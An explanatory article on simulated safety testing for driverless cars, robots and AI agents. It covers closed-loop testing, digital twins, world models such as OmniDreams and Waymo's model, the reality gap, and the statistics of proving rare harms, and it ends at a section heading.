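# Simulation and digital twins for testing autonomous vehicles, robots and AI agents

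## What a simulated safety test is

Simulated safety testing means running a machine's software in an artificial environment to learn how the machine would behave in the real world. Makers of driverless cars depend on it heavily, and makers of robots and developers of AI agents also use it. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on a computer, such as answering mail or moving files. The *system under test* is the software whose behaviour the test examines. In a driverless car, this is usually the *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as only in one city and in dry weather. In a robot, it is usually a *policy*, a learned program that turns observations and instructions into movements. Driving researchers also call learned driving programs policies.

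Road testing alone is not enough to show that an automated driving system is safe. It would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that the system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). A software update can then call for new evidence, and the testing exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find. A simulator can repeat a near-miss a thousand times without hurting anyone, but how well the results predict what the real car would do is an open question.

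### One turn of the loop

A driverless car is starting to turn left at a junction when a pedestrian steps off the kerb into its path. Testers call a description of such a situation a *scenario*. It specifies the place, the conditions, the other actors and how they move over time.

AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, consists of separate programs for driving, rendering, traffic, control and physics, arranged around a central "runtime" that coordinates them. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* gives the order in which they act. For the left turn, one cycle goes like this:

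1. The runtime holds the current state: the car is two metres into the junction, and the pedestrian has one foot on the road. From this state the renderer produces the images that the car's cameras would record at exactly that position.
2. The traffic simulator receives the same state at the same time and moves everyone else. The pedestrian may stop, hurry or carry on.
3. The driving software takes in the images and returns a plan, say a path for the next few seconds that stops the car short of the pedestrian.
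4. A controller and a simplified vehicle model work out how the car would actually move if it tried to follow that plan. A physics module keeps it on the ground.
5. The runtime takes in the new positions, and the next cycle starts from them: the renderer draws new images from where the car now is, and the pedestrian can respond to what the car has just done.

In the competition runs that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes, AlpaSim works at ten cycles a second. One complete run through a scenario is a *rollout*, and a rule turns it into a score.

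The rule for passing a test deserves as much attention as the graphics. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 269 turns, counts five ways to fail: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, not taking the turn, stalling, and never reaching the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure. That is reasonable for a benchmark of whether a model can steer round a corner, but it means a car that ran a red light and missed a pedestrian by a few centimetres would pass.

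### When the software's choices change nothing

The cycle above is a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed recording, such as one of a real left turn. The tester compares the software's plans with what the human driver did, or checks whether each plan would have hit anything. If the software plans to swing a little wide, the next frame still comes from the human's car on its original path, so the error doesn't affect what the software sees next.

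NAVSIM is the main benchmark developers use to compare end-to-end driving models, which go from camera images to a planned path. The model sees one recorded frame and plans the next four seconds. Gao and colleagues found that four leading models planned 86 to 95 percent of NAVSIM's turns successfully under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators, under a more lenient rule, the same models completed between 9 and 68 percent, depending on the model and the simulator. The turns were drivable, since replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent of them.

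The errors behind this were small. When the researchers rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction, a model failed a fifth to a third of the turns it had previously passed. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. The researchers also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than two degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when the correction was given a random sign. A two-degree heading error does not hurt a model in an open-loop test, because the next frame resets the car's heading.

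Open-loop scores also often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the driver waited for the pedestrian and the software would have passed safely behind, the software loses points. Practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) use open-loop tests mainly to check single components, such as how accurately the software detects objects. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop scores and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models. That relationship did not hold across different families.

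Many tests fall somewhere in between. In the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) and the AlpaSim runs of *Lao Siji*, the simulator generates new views for the car, so the car can react to other road users, but they only repeat their recorded movements. The pedestrian walks exactly as recorded, even if the car has arrived two seconds early and is standing in the way.

A closed-loop simulator can still be inaccurate. One model in the *LaWanle* tests passed 68 percent of the turns in one simulator and 9 percent in another, so at least one of those rates is a poor estimate of how it turns on a real street.

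### Simulators, digital twins and world models

A *simulator* is any program that imitates a real process over time. A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of one particular place, vehicle or machine, built from data about it and checked against that data. For example, a digital twin of a road junction lets a tester simulate a left turn with that junction's kerbs and sight lines, rather than a generic left turn that any driving simulator could include.

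Writers disagree about how closely a digital twin must be linked to its original. TechTarget's definition requires the real object, a virtual representation of it, and data that link the two. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) is stricter and requires a real-time link in both directions, so that data from the object update the copy and commands from the copy can change the object. Driving researchers often use the term more loosely. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the twin of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, as both a synthetic world to train in and a digital layer over the real track.

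A *world model* is a learned model that predicts or generates the next observations from past observations and the actions taken. It learns what tends to come next from large amounts of video, whereas a conventional simulator computes the camera image from geometry that somebody has built or reconstructed.

One test can involve all of these categories. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model, trained on 21,000 hours of driving, that replaces the renderer in AlpaSim. AlpaSim keeps track of where the car and the pedestrian are, and OmniDreams generates the next camera frames from that state, the previous frames and a text description of the weather and light. If the map came from a real junction and had been checked against it, the set-up would also count as a digital twin. Generating the images separately from the state allows a new kind of error. If an image left out the pedestrian,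 the state would still contain one, and the software would be driving towards a person it couldn't see.

### What is real and what is simulated

Engineers name driving tests after the part of the real system they put in the loop. The European Union's *Principles for Credibility Assessment for Using Virtual Toolchain in ADS Validation* define the main types. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs on ordinary computers against a simulated world. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds the final hardware of some part of the vehicle, such as its control computer, and feeds it simulated inputs. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a complete real vehicle drives on a track or test bed while a simulator supplies some or all of its surroundings.

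These labels leave a good deal open. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who classified 235 studies of the subject, therefore split a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real, simulated or a mixture:

- *Scenario*, in a narrower sense than above: the layout of the road, the weather and the light.
- *Actors*: the pedestrian and the other traffic.
- *Perception*: the sensors and what they deliver to the software.
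- *Localisation*: the car's estimate of its own position and motion.
- *Actuation*: steering, brakes and throttle, and how the car moves in response.
- *Control computer*: the machine that runs the driving software, and the software on it.

Two vehicle-in-the-loop systems show why the list is useful. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) puts virtual road users in front of a real car with real sensors. Its developers ran 40 variations of dangerous scenarios with two driving systems and found the modular one more cautious around obstacles than the one that had learned to drive end to end. AD-VILS, another of the systems Lambertenghi and colleagues classified, also uses a real car, with real actuation, localisation and control computer, but simulates the sensor data. Low sun in the camera could therefore affect how the car drives in a Sim-on-Wheels test, but it could affect an AD-VILS test only if the simulation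 included it.

### The reality gap

The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It can arise in any of the six parts, and it can make the test's verdict wrong in two ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term *false confidence* when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality because the simulation was easier. For example, a car might detect a simulated pedestrian against a clean background but miss a real one wearing a dark coat at dusk, so a dangerous car could be allowed on the road. A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality. For example, the car might brake hard in the middle of a junction because a smear in the rendered image looks like an obstacle, and engineers would then waste time and money on a defect the car does not have.

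Comparing simulated and real images by eye is an unreliable way to measure the gap between them, because a visible difference may have no effect on the car's behaviour and an invisible one may change it. Under the European Union text, the accuracy of a simulation model is assessed "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool", so the same simulator can be accurate enough to support one conclusion and far too inaccurate to support another.

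### Three claims that a test can support

People draw three different conclusions from simulated tests. A *ranking claim* says that one system is better than another, a *rate claim* that a system fails at a given rate, and a *rare-harm claim* that it causes serious harm less often than some very low limit. The examples here are invented:

| | Driving | Robotics | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The new software hits fewer pedestrians in left turns than the old | Policy A picks up a cup more often than policy B | Agent A deletes the wrong file less often than agent B |
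| Rate | The car fails one left turn in 200 | The arm drops one cup in 20 | The agent deletes a wrong file in one task in 500 |
| Rare harm | The car kills someone less than once in 300 million kilometres | The robot seriously injures a bystander less than once in ten million hours | The agent destroys a company's only copy of its records less than once in ten million tasks |

Published results often support a comparison between two versions of a system but look like estimates of its real-world crash rate. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a faster version of an existing driving model, reports that the collision rate over 100 AlpaSim clips fell from 0.19 to 0.15. With so few clips, this is only weak evidence that speeding the model up did not make it worse. The 0.15 is also not a rate for real roads. If the clips were 20 seconds long, like AlpaSim's standard scenes, it would mean a crash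 about every two minutes.

In robotics, *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tested two policies both in simulation and on a real arm, in nine combinations of scene and task. In eight of the nine, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real arm. But the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

How can a simulator be so wrong about the numbers and so right about the order? Write J(A) for the real average score of policy A, Ĵ(A) for its simulated score, and e(A) for the error, J(A) − Ĵ(A). Then

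J(A) − J(B) = [Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

Only the difference between the two errors matters for the ranking. If the simulator underestimates both policies' scores by 30 points, the errors cancel. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) work out when to expect this. The error e(A) comes from the model's mistakes at each step, averaged over the situations policy A encounters. Two policies that encounter similar situations, where the model makes similar mistakes, will have similar errors. Ariq and Ahmad tested the idea on 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. The learned model put the policies in nearly the right order, with a rank agreement of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

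These errors do not always cancel. For a robot task of putting a carrot in a bowl, *AnyRank* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between policies' scores in a world model and in reality, so the world-model scores gave almost no information about real performance. Ranking more candidates also makes it more likely that the top one is there because of an error in its favour. With the walking figure, choosing the policy with the highest model score from 32 candidates instead of 8 nearly doubled the average performance gap between the chosen policy and the best one available.

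A simulator's errors can cancel out when two systems are compared, but not when the claim is that one system rarely causes harm, because that claim depends on a single absolute number very close to zero. Suppose the old driving software really injures someone on 3 trips in a million and the new software on 2, and the simulator leaves out one cause, such as pedestrians who stumble out from behind parked vans, that accounts for 1.9 injuries per million trips with either version. The simulated rates will then be 1.1 for the old software and 0.1 for the new. The ranking and the size of the improvement are both right, but a company whose limit is 0.5 would release the new software, even though its true injury rate is four times that limit. A few hundred trials on a real track would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, since an injury that happens on two trips in a million will almost certainly not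 happen in any of them.

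## How simulated worlds are built, from physics engines to world models

Whether a simulator includes the pedestrian behind the parked van depends largely on how its makers built it. The four main methods are to model a scene by hand and calculate how everything in it moves, replay a recording of real traffic, reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, or train a world model to generate what the sensors would record. Many current driving simulators combine these methods, each of which produces different kinds of errors.

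### Scenes built by hand

To build a scene by hand, artists model the road, buildings and vehicles as three-dimensional objects, and programmers write the rules for how they move. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from 2017, works this way. Robot developers often use Isaac Sim, a simulator from NVIDIA, or MuJoCo, which Google DeepMind maintains. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes other driving simulators, such as Waymax, that omit realistic images so that they can run many simplified worlds at once.

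The movement comes from a *physics engine*, a program that stores the mass, position and speed of every body and updates them in very small steps. In MuJoCo's default settings a step is two thousandths of a second. For a robot arm, each step solves the equation

M(q)·dv/dt + c(q, v) = τ + Jᵀf.

The positions of the joints are q and their speeds are v. M describes how the arm's mass is distributed, c combines gravity and the forces caused by the arm's own motion, and τ is what the motors apply. The contact force wherever the arm touches something is f, and Jᵀ converts it into a push on the joints. The engine solves for the acceleration dv/dt, advances the simulation by one time step and repeats. A renderer then uses the new positions to compute what each camera would record.

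A test in such a world repeats exactly, and the tester knows where everything is. The equations also hold in situations that nobody has recorded. The tester can easily put a pedestrian behind a van and run the scene at twenty walking speeds.

Contact is usually the weakest part of the physics, because it depends on friction and on how far surfaces give, and engineers have to estimate both. For example, a simulated car braking hard from 50 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stops in about 12 metres. If the real road is damp and the coefficient is 0.6, the car needs about 16 metres, so it would hit a pedestrian standing 14 metres away whom the simulated car would have missed.

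The other weak point is content, because the world contains only what somebody thought of and had time to build. An artist's street also rarely quite matches the real camera images that the software was trained on. Both problems are worst for rare events.

### Replayed recordings

In replay simulation, a fleet of cars records ordinary traffic, software tracks every vehicle and pedestrian in the recording, and the simulator moves each of them along its recorded path while the system under test drives its own car. The simulated traffic includes hesitations and small acts of rudeness that no programmer would have scripted. Replay is also cheaper than road testing. Baidu, the Chinese robotaxi operator, puts each new version of its driving model through more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing with a safety operator on board, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026).

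Because the recorded road users don't react, a small change in the software can make the scene unrealistic. Baidu's Wang Liang, as reported by Gasgoo, gives the example of an updated driving model that changes lanes one second earlier than the old one did.

When the other cars replay recorded paths, a harmless manoeuvre can end in a crash. If the software brakes slightly earlier than the human driver did, the car behind stays on its recorded path and drives into it. Rear-end collisions are common in some published results. When NVIDIA tested its driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on 574 recorded scenes, the collision rate was 6.9 percent, of which 5.3 percentage points were collisions at the rear. If the following cars were replayed from a recording, some of these collisions are probably false alarms, since a real driver would have braked.

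Replaying a recording can also lead to the opposite and more dangerous mistake, in which the software passes a test that it would have failed on a real road. For example, a driver in the recording may have slowed down to let the human-driven car in. The replayed car slows down at the same moment even if the software cuts in without signalling. Developers can replace the replayed road users with simulated ones that react, but they then need a model of how people react, and that model's errors affect the result.

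### Streets reconstructed from camera images

Reconstruction also starts from a recording, but uses it to build the place itself. The most common method is *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a street as a cloud of millions of soft-edged coloured blobs. It works roughly as follows:

1. A car drives down the street with several synchronised cameras, and software works out where each camera was when it took each image.
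2. The program fills the space with blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity.
3. It projects the blobs onto the image plane of one of the recorded cameras and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ), where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that the blobs in front let through.
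4. It compares the result with the real photograph, adjusts the blobs slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Each moving vehicle has its own cloud, so a tester can move it. The finished scene can look almost exactly like the recording, and developers can have one soon after a road incident, without waiting for an artist to build it. NuRec, AlpaSim's default renderer, works this way.

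Step 4 does not penalise a misplaced blob that looks right from the recorded camera positions. When the simulated car moves somewhere the real car never went, these mistakes appear as blur, ghost images, holes and floating bits of geometry. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* measured this by replaying the same driven paths through NuRec and through OmniDreams, NVIDIA's world model. It used Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real video, with lower values meaning a closer match. The two had comparable scores near the recorded path, but further away NuRec's score got sharply worse, while OmniDreams's changed much less.

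Walking people are also hard for the method, because their shape changes from one image to the next.

In NVIDIA's tests, AlpaSim's scoring rule counts a collision or a drive off the road only if the car is within four metres of the recorded path. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming the driving software for bad images, but a car could swerve five metres off that path to avoid a pedestrian and hit a lamp post, and the collision would not count.

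There are two partial ways round the problem. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2025) uses places that several cars drove through, or one car at different times, so real images exist from positions off the first car's path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps departures from the recorded path small. It reconstructs a set of views around the recorded position in advance, gets a plan from the driving software for each, and gives most weight to the views closest to where the software's first plan would have taken the car. This gives some idea of whether the car can recover from a small error, without a full closed-loop run.

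### World models

A world model can do without a reconstructed scene. It is a neural network that learns a probability distribution,

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ, c),

where oₜ is what the car's sensors record at time t and aₜ is the car's action. The last term, c, stands for any further controls, such as a map, the positions of other road users or a description of the weather. In each cycle of a closed-loop test, the simulator draws one sample from the distribution to serve as the next camera images. Since the pedestrian at the junction might stop or walk on, two runs from the same starting point can end differently, unless the tester fixes the pedestrian's path through c.

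*X-World* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, gives a fairly full account of how to train such a model. The team started from WAN 2.2, a general video generator with five billion parameters, and continued training it on ten-second clips from seven cameras. Each clip came with a record of what the car did, where the lanes and other road users were, and a written description. An encoder first compresses the video. The training program then takes the compressed future y₀, mixes it with random noise y₁,

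yₛ = (1 − s)·y₀ + s·y₁, with s drawn at random between 0 and 1,

and gives the network the mixture along with the past frames, the action and the controls. The network learns to predict y₁ − y₀, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. To generate new video, the program starts with pure noise and follows that direction backwards. This takes about 50 steps for high quality.

X-World takes the action as four numbers for each moment: speed, curvature, roll and pitch. In training, these numbers come from the recorded car, so the network can learn that the scene slides right when the car turns left. In a test, they come from the driving software's plan.

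How well this works for unusual actions depends on how often the recordings contain them. In a breakdown of XPeng's data by acceleration and braking, 74.8 percent was normal driving and 21.0 percent was standing still. The remaining 4 percent or so included everything else, such as the hard braking that matters most in a safety test.

A network trained on recordings of competent drivers could also learn the wrong cause and effect. Drivers mostly keep going at a junction because nobody is in the way, but the network could simply associate keeping going with an empty road. When reckless software then drives straight at a pedestrian, the network might generate a pedestrian who steps back.

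Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish between a video whose frames fit together and a video that shows one consistent world. If a cyclist passes behind a bus and comes out as a different person, every frame may follow smoothly from the one before, but this couldn't happen on a real street.

### Why errors build up

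In ordinary training, the network predicts the next frames from real past frames. In a rollout, it predicts them from frames it generated itself, which contain small mistakes that were not in its training data. This leads to slightly larger mistakes, which become part of the input for the next step.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose each step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by a factor a. After n steps the total is

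e·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

OmniDreams generates its four-camera video in blocks of 16 frames, so a 20-second scene takes about 38 steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error e, the final error is 38e when a is 1 and about 108e when a is 1.05. A network that amplifies its errors only slightly can therefore produce good video for five seconds and poor video after twenty.

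XPeng and NVIDIA both try to prevent this with Self Forcing, a technique in which the network generates a stretch of video from its own earlier output during training, and the training program corrects the whole stretch. NVIDIA then added a second round of training that used a teacher model trained on longer clips. Without the second round, the FVD of 20-second scenes rose from 109 in the first five seconds to 409 in the last five. With it, FVD rose less, from 96 to 268, but the last five seconds were still almost three times as far from real video as the first five.

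Memory is a related limit. The four-camera OmniDreams model can refer back directly to only the last 32 frames, about one second of driving, and the first frame of the scene. If a van hides a parked motorcycle for three seconds, the simulator still has the motorcycle's position, but the network has little information about its appearance. *WAM-Sim0.1* (November 2026) starts from the trained OmniDreams network and adds a longer memory to address this. Its developers also built a test set of 350 long clips that includes objects that disappear and reappear.

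Generating video in blocks also delays the driving software's reactions, which matters in emergencies. In the four-camera version, the movements of the car and everyone else are fixed for each 0.53-second block. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than seven metres in that time before the software can respond to anything new. Smaller blocks would reduce the delay, and *ZYT-World* (2026) aims for control at every time step.

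### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced its own world model. Most driving companies train theirs only on recordings from their own cars, but Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to driving. The idea is that Genie 3's training videos include things Waymo's cars have never encountered, and the announcement gives examples such as a tornado, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

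Waymo's cars use cameras and *lidar*, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data in the format of its own sensors as well as camera images. Lidar output is no longer unusual. *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, describes a much smaller model that produces it along with video from seven cameras.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

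- *Driving action.* They can send the car down a different route from the one it really took, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. A scene can begin as a replay of a real event and continue as generated video.
- *Scene layout.* They can change the road, the traffic lights and what other road users do.
- *Language.* A written instruction can change the weather or the time of day, or call up an entirely new scene.

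The model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the scene comes from real footage, but that applies only to the part of the scene the camera filmed. A single forward-facing camera doesn't record a cyclist beside the rear wheel or take laser measurements, so the model has to generate both.

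Long scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow street, take a lot of compute to generate and are hard to keep stable. Waymo built a more efficient variant for these scenes, and the announcement shows it simulating a stopped car on a freeway and an SUV making a U-turn.

Waymo published no validation figures for any of this. Its announcement cites nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation, but neither number measures the model's accuracy. Waymo doesn't give an error for the generated lidar distances or report how long a scene stays stable, and it describes the saving from the efficient variant only as "dramatic". It also doesn't compare how its software drives in generated scenes with how it drives in the matching real ones. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the absence of benchmark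 results and independent evaluations.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generated videos with the same traffic layout and conditions as real ones, fed both to a driving planner and compared its responses. This measures the effect on the driving software, which a comparison by eye can't do. Waymo credits several of these researchers for work on the new model and may well have run the same comparison on it, but its announcement doesn't report any results.

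One scene in the announcement shows a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that three months later Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water.

### GAIA-3, X-World and OmniDreams

Three other developers have described world models for the same purpose. GAIA-3 comes from the British company Wayve and follows its GAIA-2.

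| | Starting point | Sensor data | Published evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Genie 3 | Cameras and lidar | Example scenes |
| GAIA-3 | Ten times as much training data as GAIA-2; 15 billion parameters | Cameras | Company statements |
| X-World | WAN 2.2; 5 billion parameters | Seven cameras | Example scenes |
| OmniDreams | NVIDIA's video model Cosmos; 2 billion parameters | Four cameras in the main version | Measures of image quality; a ranking of four driving models |

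Wayve makes the strongest claim and gives the least evidence for it. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that in early studies GAIA-3 tests closely mirrored real driving results, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. The match with real driving would be the right kind of evidence if the article gave the number of tests, the outcomes compared and the size of the differences. Discarding fewer synthetic tests saves Wayve resources but doesn't establish that the remaining ones are accurate. Wayve and the University of Warwick are also partners in DriveSafeSim, a project that the UK government funds to find out whether safety evaluations can rely on such models.

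GAIA-3 is designed to vary one aspect of a scene at a time. It can generate a dangerous version of an ordinary scene, change the scene's appearance, or show it as a different vehicle's cameras would record it. *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar controls in the earlier model, which takes as input the car's actions and the position, size and direction of every other road user.

XPeng's paper shows how engineers would like to use such controls. In one recording, a car waits behind another that turns out to be parked, and X-World continues the scene with the driving software going round it. In another, the team inserts a cyclist who darts out from behind a black car, and the software stops in time. Both videos run as intended, and the paper includes a 24-second scene without obvious drift. But the original camera may never have recorded the road beyond the parked car, in which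 case X-World could only generate a likely-looking one. If a van was coming the other way, the real manoeuvre would have been dangerous. The paper reports no numerical scores and no comparison with real drives.

OmniDreams is the most cautious of the three designs because AlpaSim still tracks where everything is. For each new frame, the system draws the lanes and other road users as a diagram of lines and boxes, seen from the car's next position, and OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic images. X-World can also accept the positions of other road users, but when the tester leaves them out, the network determines where the traffic goes. Because AlpaSim sets the positions, OmniDreams can't make a pedestrian step back, even if that would make the video more typical. It can still draw the pedestrian badly, and NVIDIA checks for this by running standard object and lane detectors on the generated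 images.

The hybrid also has the best evidence behind it. NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams, keeping everything else the same. The models ranked in the same order by total incidents both times. This falls well short of showing that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, as NVIDIA concludes, because the reference was another simulator. NVIDIA's case for trusting NuRec applies only close to the recorded path, where a world model is least needed. The ranking was also easy to get right, since three of the four were the same model with four cameras, two cameras and one, and they finished in that order. The result supports a modest claim that OmniDreams can rank models on ordinary driving, but not that it can measure their incident rates or test them in events such as tornadoes.

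### Events nobody recorded

Every check described so far needs something real to compare with. FVD needs real video of similar scenes, and the planner comparison in *Drive&Gen* needs real video of the same scene. The detectors NVIDIA uses can confirm that a generated image contains a car where the simulator put one, but not that the car moves as a real one would. A robotics laboratory can often repeat a generated scene on a real arm the same afternoon, but a driving company can't recreate a generated tornado on a real road.

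A world model's output is harder to check in the scenes where the model is most useful. If a generated scene is close to one that Waymo has recorded, engineers can check it against the recording, but they could also have used the recording itself. Waymo built on Genie 3 to generate scenes for which no recording exists. Developers could train a model without any of their snow recordings, have it generate snow, and compare the results with the recordings. This would be a good test for snow, but how far a good result would carry over to floods is a matter of judgement. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

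General progress in world models reduces some of the errors. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* notes that details still drift and objects sometimes change or vanish. Longer, steadier scenes make testing easier but don't supply the missing record.

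Engineers can judge whether Waymo's generated elephant looks and walks like a real one, because there is plenty of film of elephants. The simulated lidar is harder to check, because the model learned from city traffic how video relates to laser returns and has to extend that relationship to a very large animal with wrinkled skin. The elephant's reaction to a driverless car approaching at 40 km/h is the hardest to check. If the car stops, the test has shown that the software brakes when it receives those particular images and distances, but Waymo has no recording to check whether a real elephant would have produced them.

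## What simulated miles can prove in statistical terms

Even a simulator with none of these faults would have to run many miles without an accident to show that accidents are rare. For fatal crashes on real roads, the distance required is hundreds of millions of kilometres, and the short calculation behind that figure applies to simulated miles too.

### The 3/n rule and RAND's 275 million miles

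Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance p of a fatal crash, whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were large, a clean record would be an unlikely stroke of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which that luck would have a chance of less than 5 percent. The largest p that survives satisfies

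e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without an event, we can be 95 percent confident that the event rate is below about 3/n per mile. For example, a million miles without a death is still compatible with a rate of one death every 333,000 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car must cover 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

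That is the easiest version of the question, because it only asks for an upper limit. To measure a death rate, a tester has to observe deaths. The relative error of a rate based on x events is about 1.96/√x, so an estimate that is good to within 20 percent needs 96 of them. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles for three questions and three kinds of event:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
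|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can drive the miles listed in the last two columns. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, more than any figure in those columns but less than any in the first. However, the calculation assumes that the car never changes, so strictly speaking each software update restarts the count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need other methods, including simulation, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

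### Running the dangerous situations more often

A simulator can drive 275 million miles without endangering anyone, but almost all of them would be as uneventful as real ones. *Importance sampling* avoids most of this waste. The tester runs dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, and then gives each result a smaller weight to make up for it. Let x be one simulated trip, P(x) its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate per trip, from n simulated trips, is

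(1/n) · Σᵢ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where C is 1 for a trip with a crash and 0 for any other trip.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in, in which another car pulls in much too close, happens on one trip in 10,000, and the driving software crashes in 2 percent of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is then 2 crashes per million trips. A tester who copied real traffic would need about 50 million simulated trips to see 100 crashes. If the tester instead runs 10,000 trips and stages a cut-in on half of them, about 100 of the 5,000 cut-ins will end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by the real cut-in rate divided by the staged rate, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 per million trips. This estimate is about as precise as the one from 50 million trips and takes one five-thousandth as many trips.

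Reductions on this scale are realistic. Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied the method to unsafe cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) and found that 1,000 simulated miles exposed a modelled car to as many challenges as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. Engineers also use the method to test systems that prevent aircraft collisions (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

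The weight depends on the real frequency of cut-ins, which the tester has to get from outside the simulator. If cut-ins really happen on three trips in 10,000, the true crash rate is 6 per million, but the estimate is still 2 per million. Running a million simulated trips instead of 10,000 would reduce the statistical error to about 2 percent, but the estimate would still be a third of the true rate.

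The accuracy of the estimate also depends on whether the tester has correctly guessed which trips are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected bug causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million, raising the true rate from 2 to 3 per million. With only 5,000 ordinary trips, the test has a 99.5 percent chance of missing the bug and giving an estimate of about 2. In the other 0.5 percent of cases, the crash has a weight of about 2 and the estimate jumps to around 200 per million. These estimates average 3, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

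Part of this problem doesn't arise for AI agents, because the model behind an agent assigns a probability to everything it produces, so P(x) comes from the model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights to make a rare behaviour more common, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of about one in a billion. The method accounts for randomness in the agent's own actions, but not for how often users or websites put the agent in a dangerous situation.

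### Where the real frequencies come from

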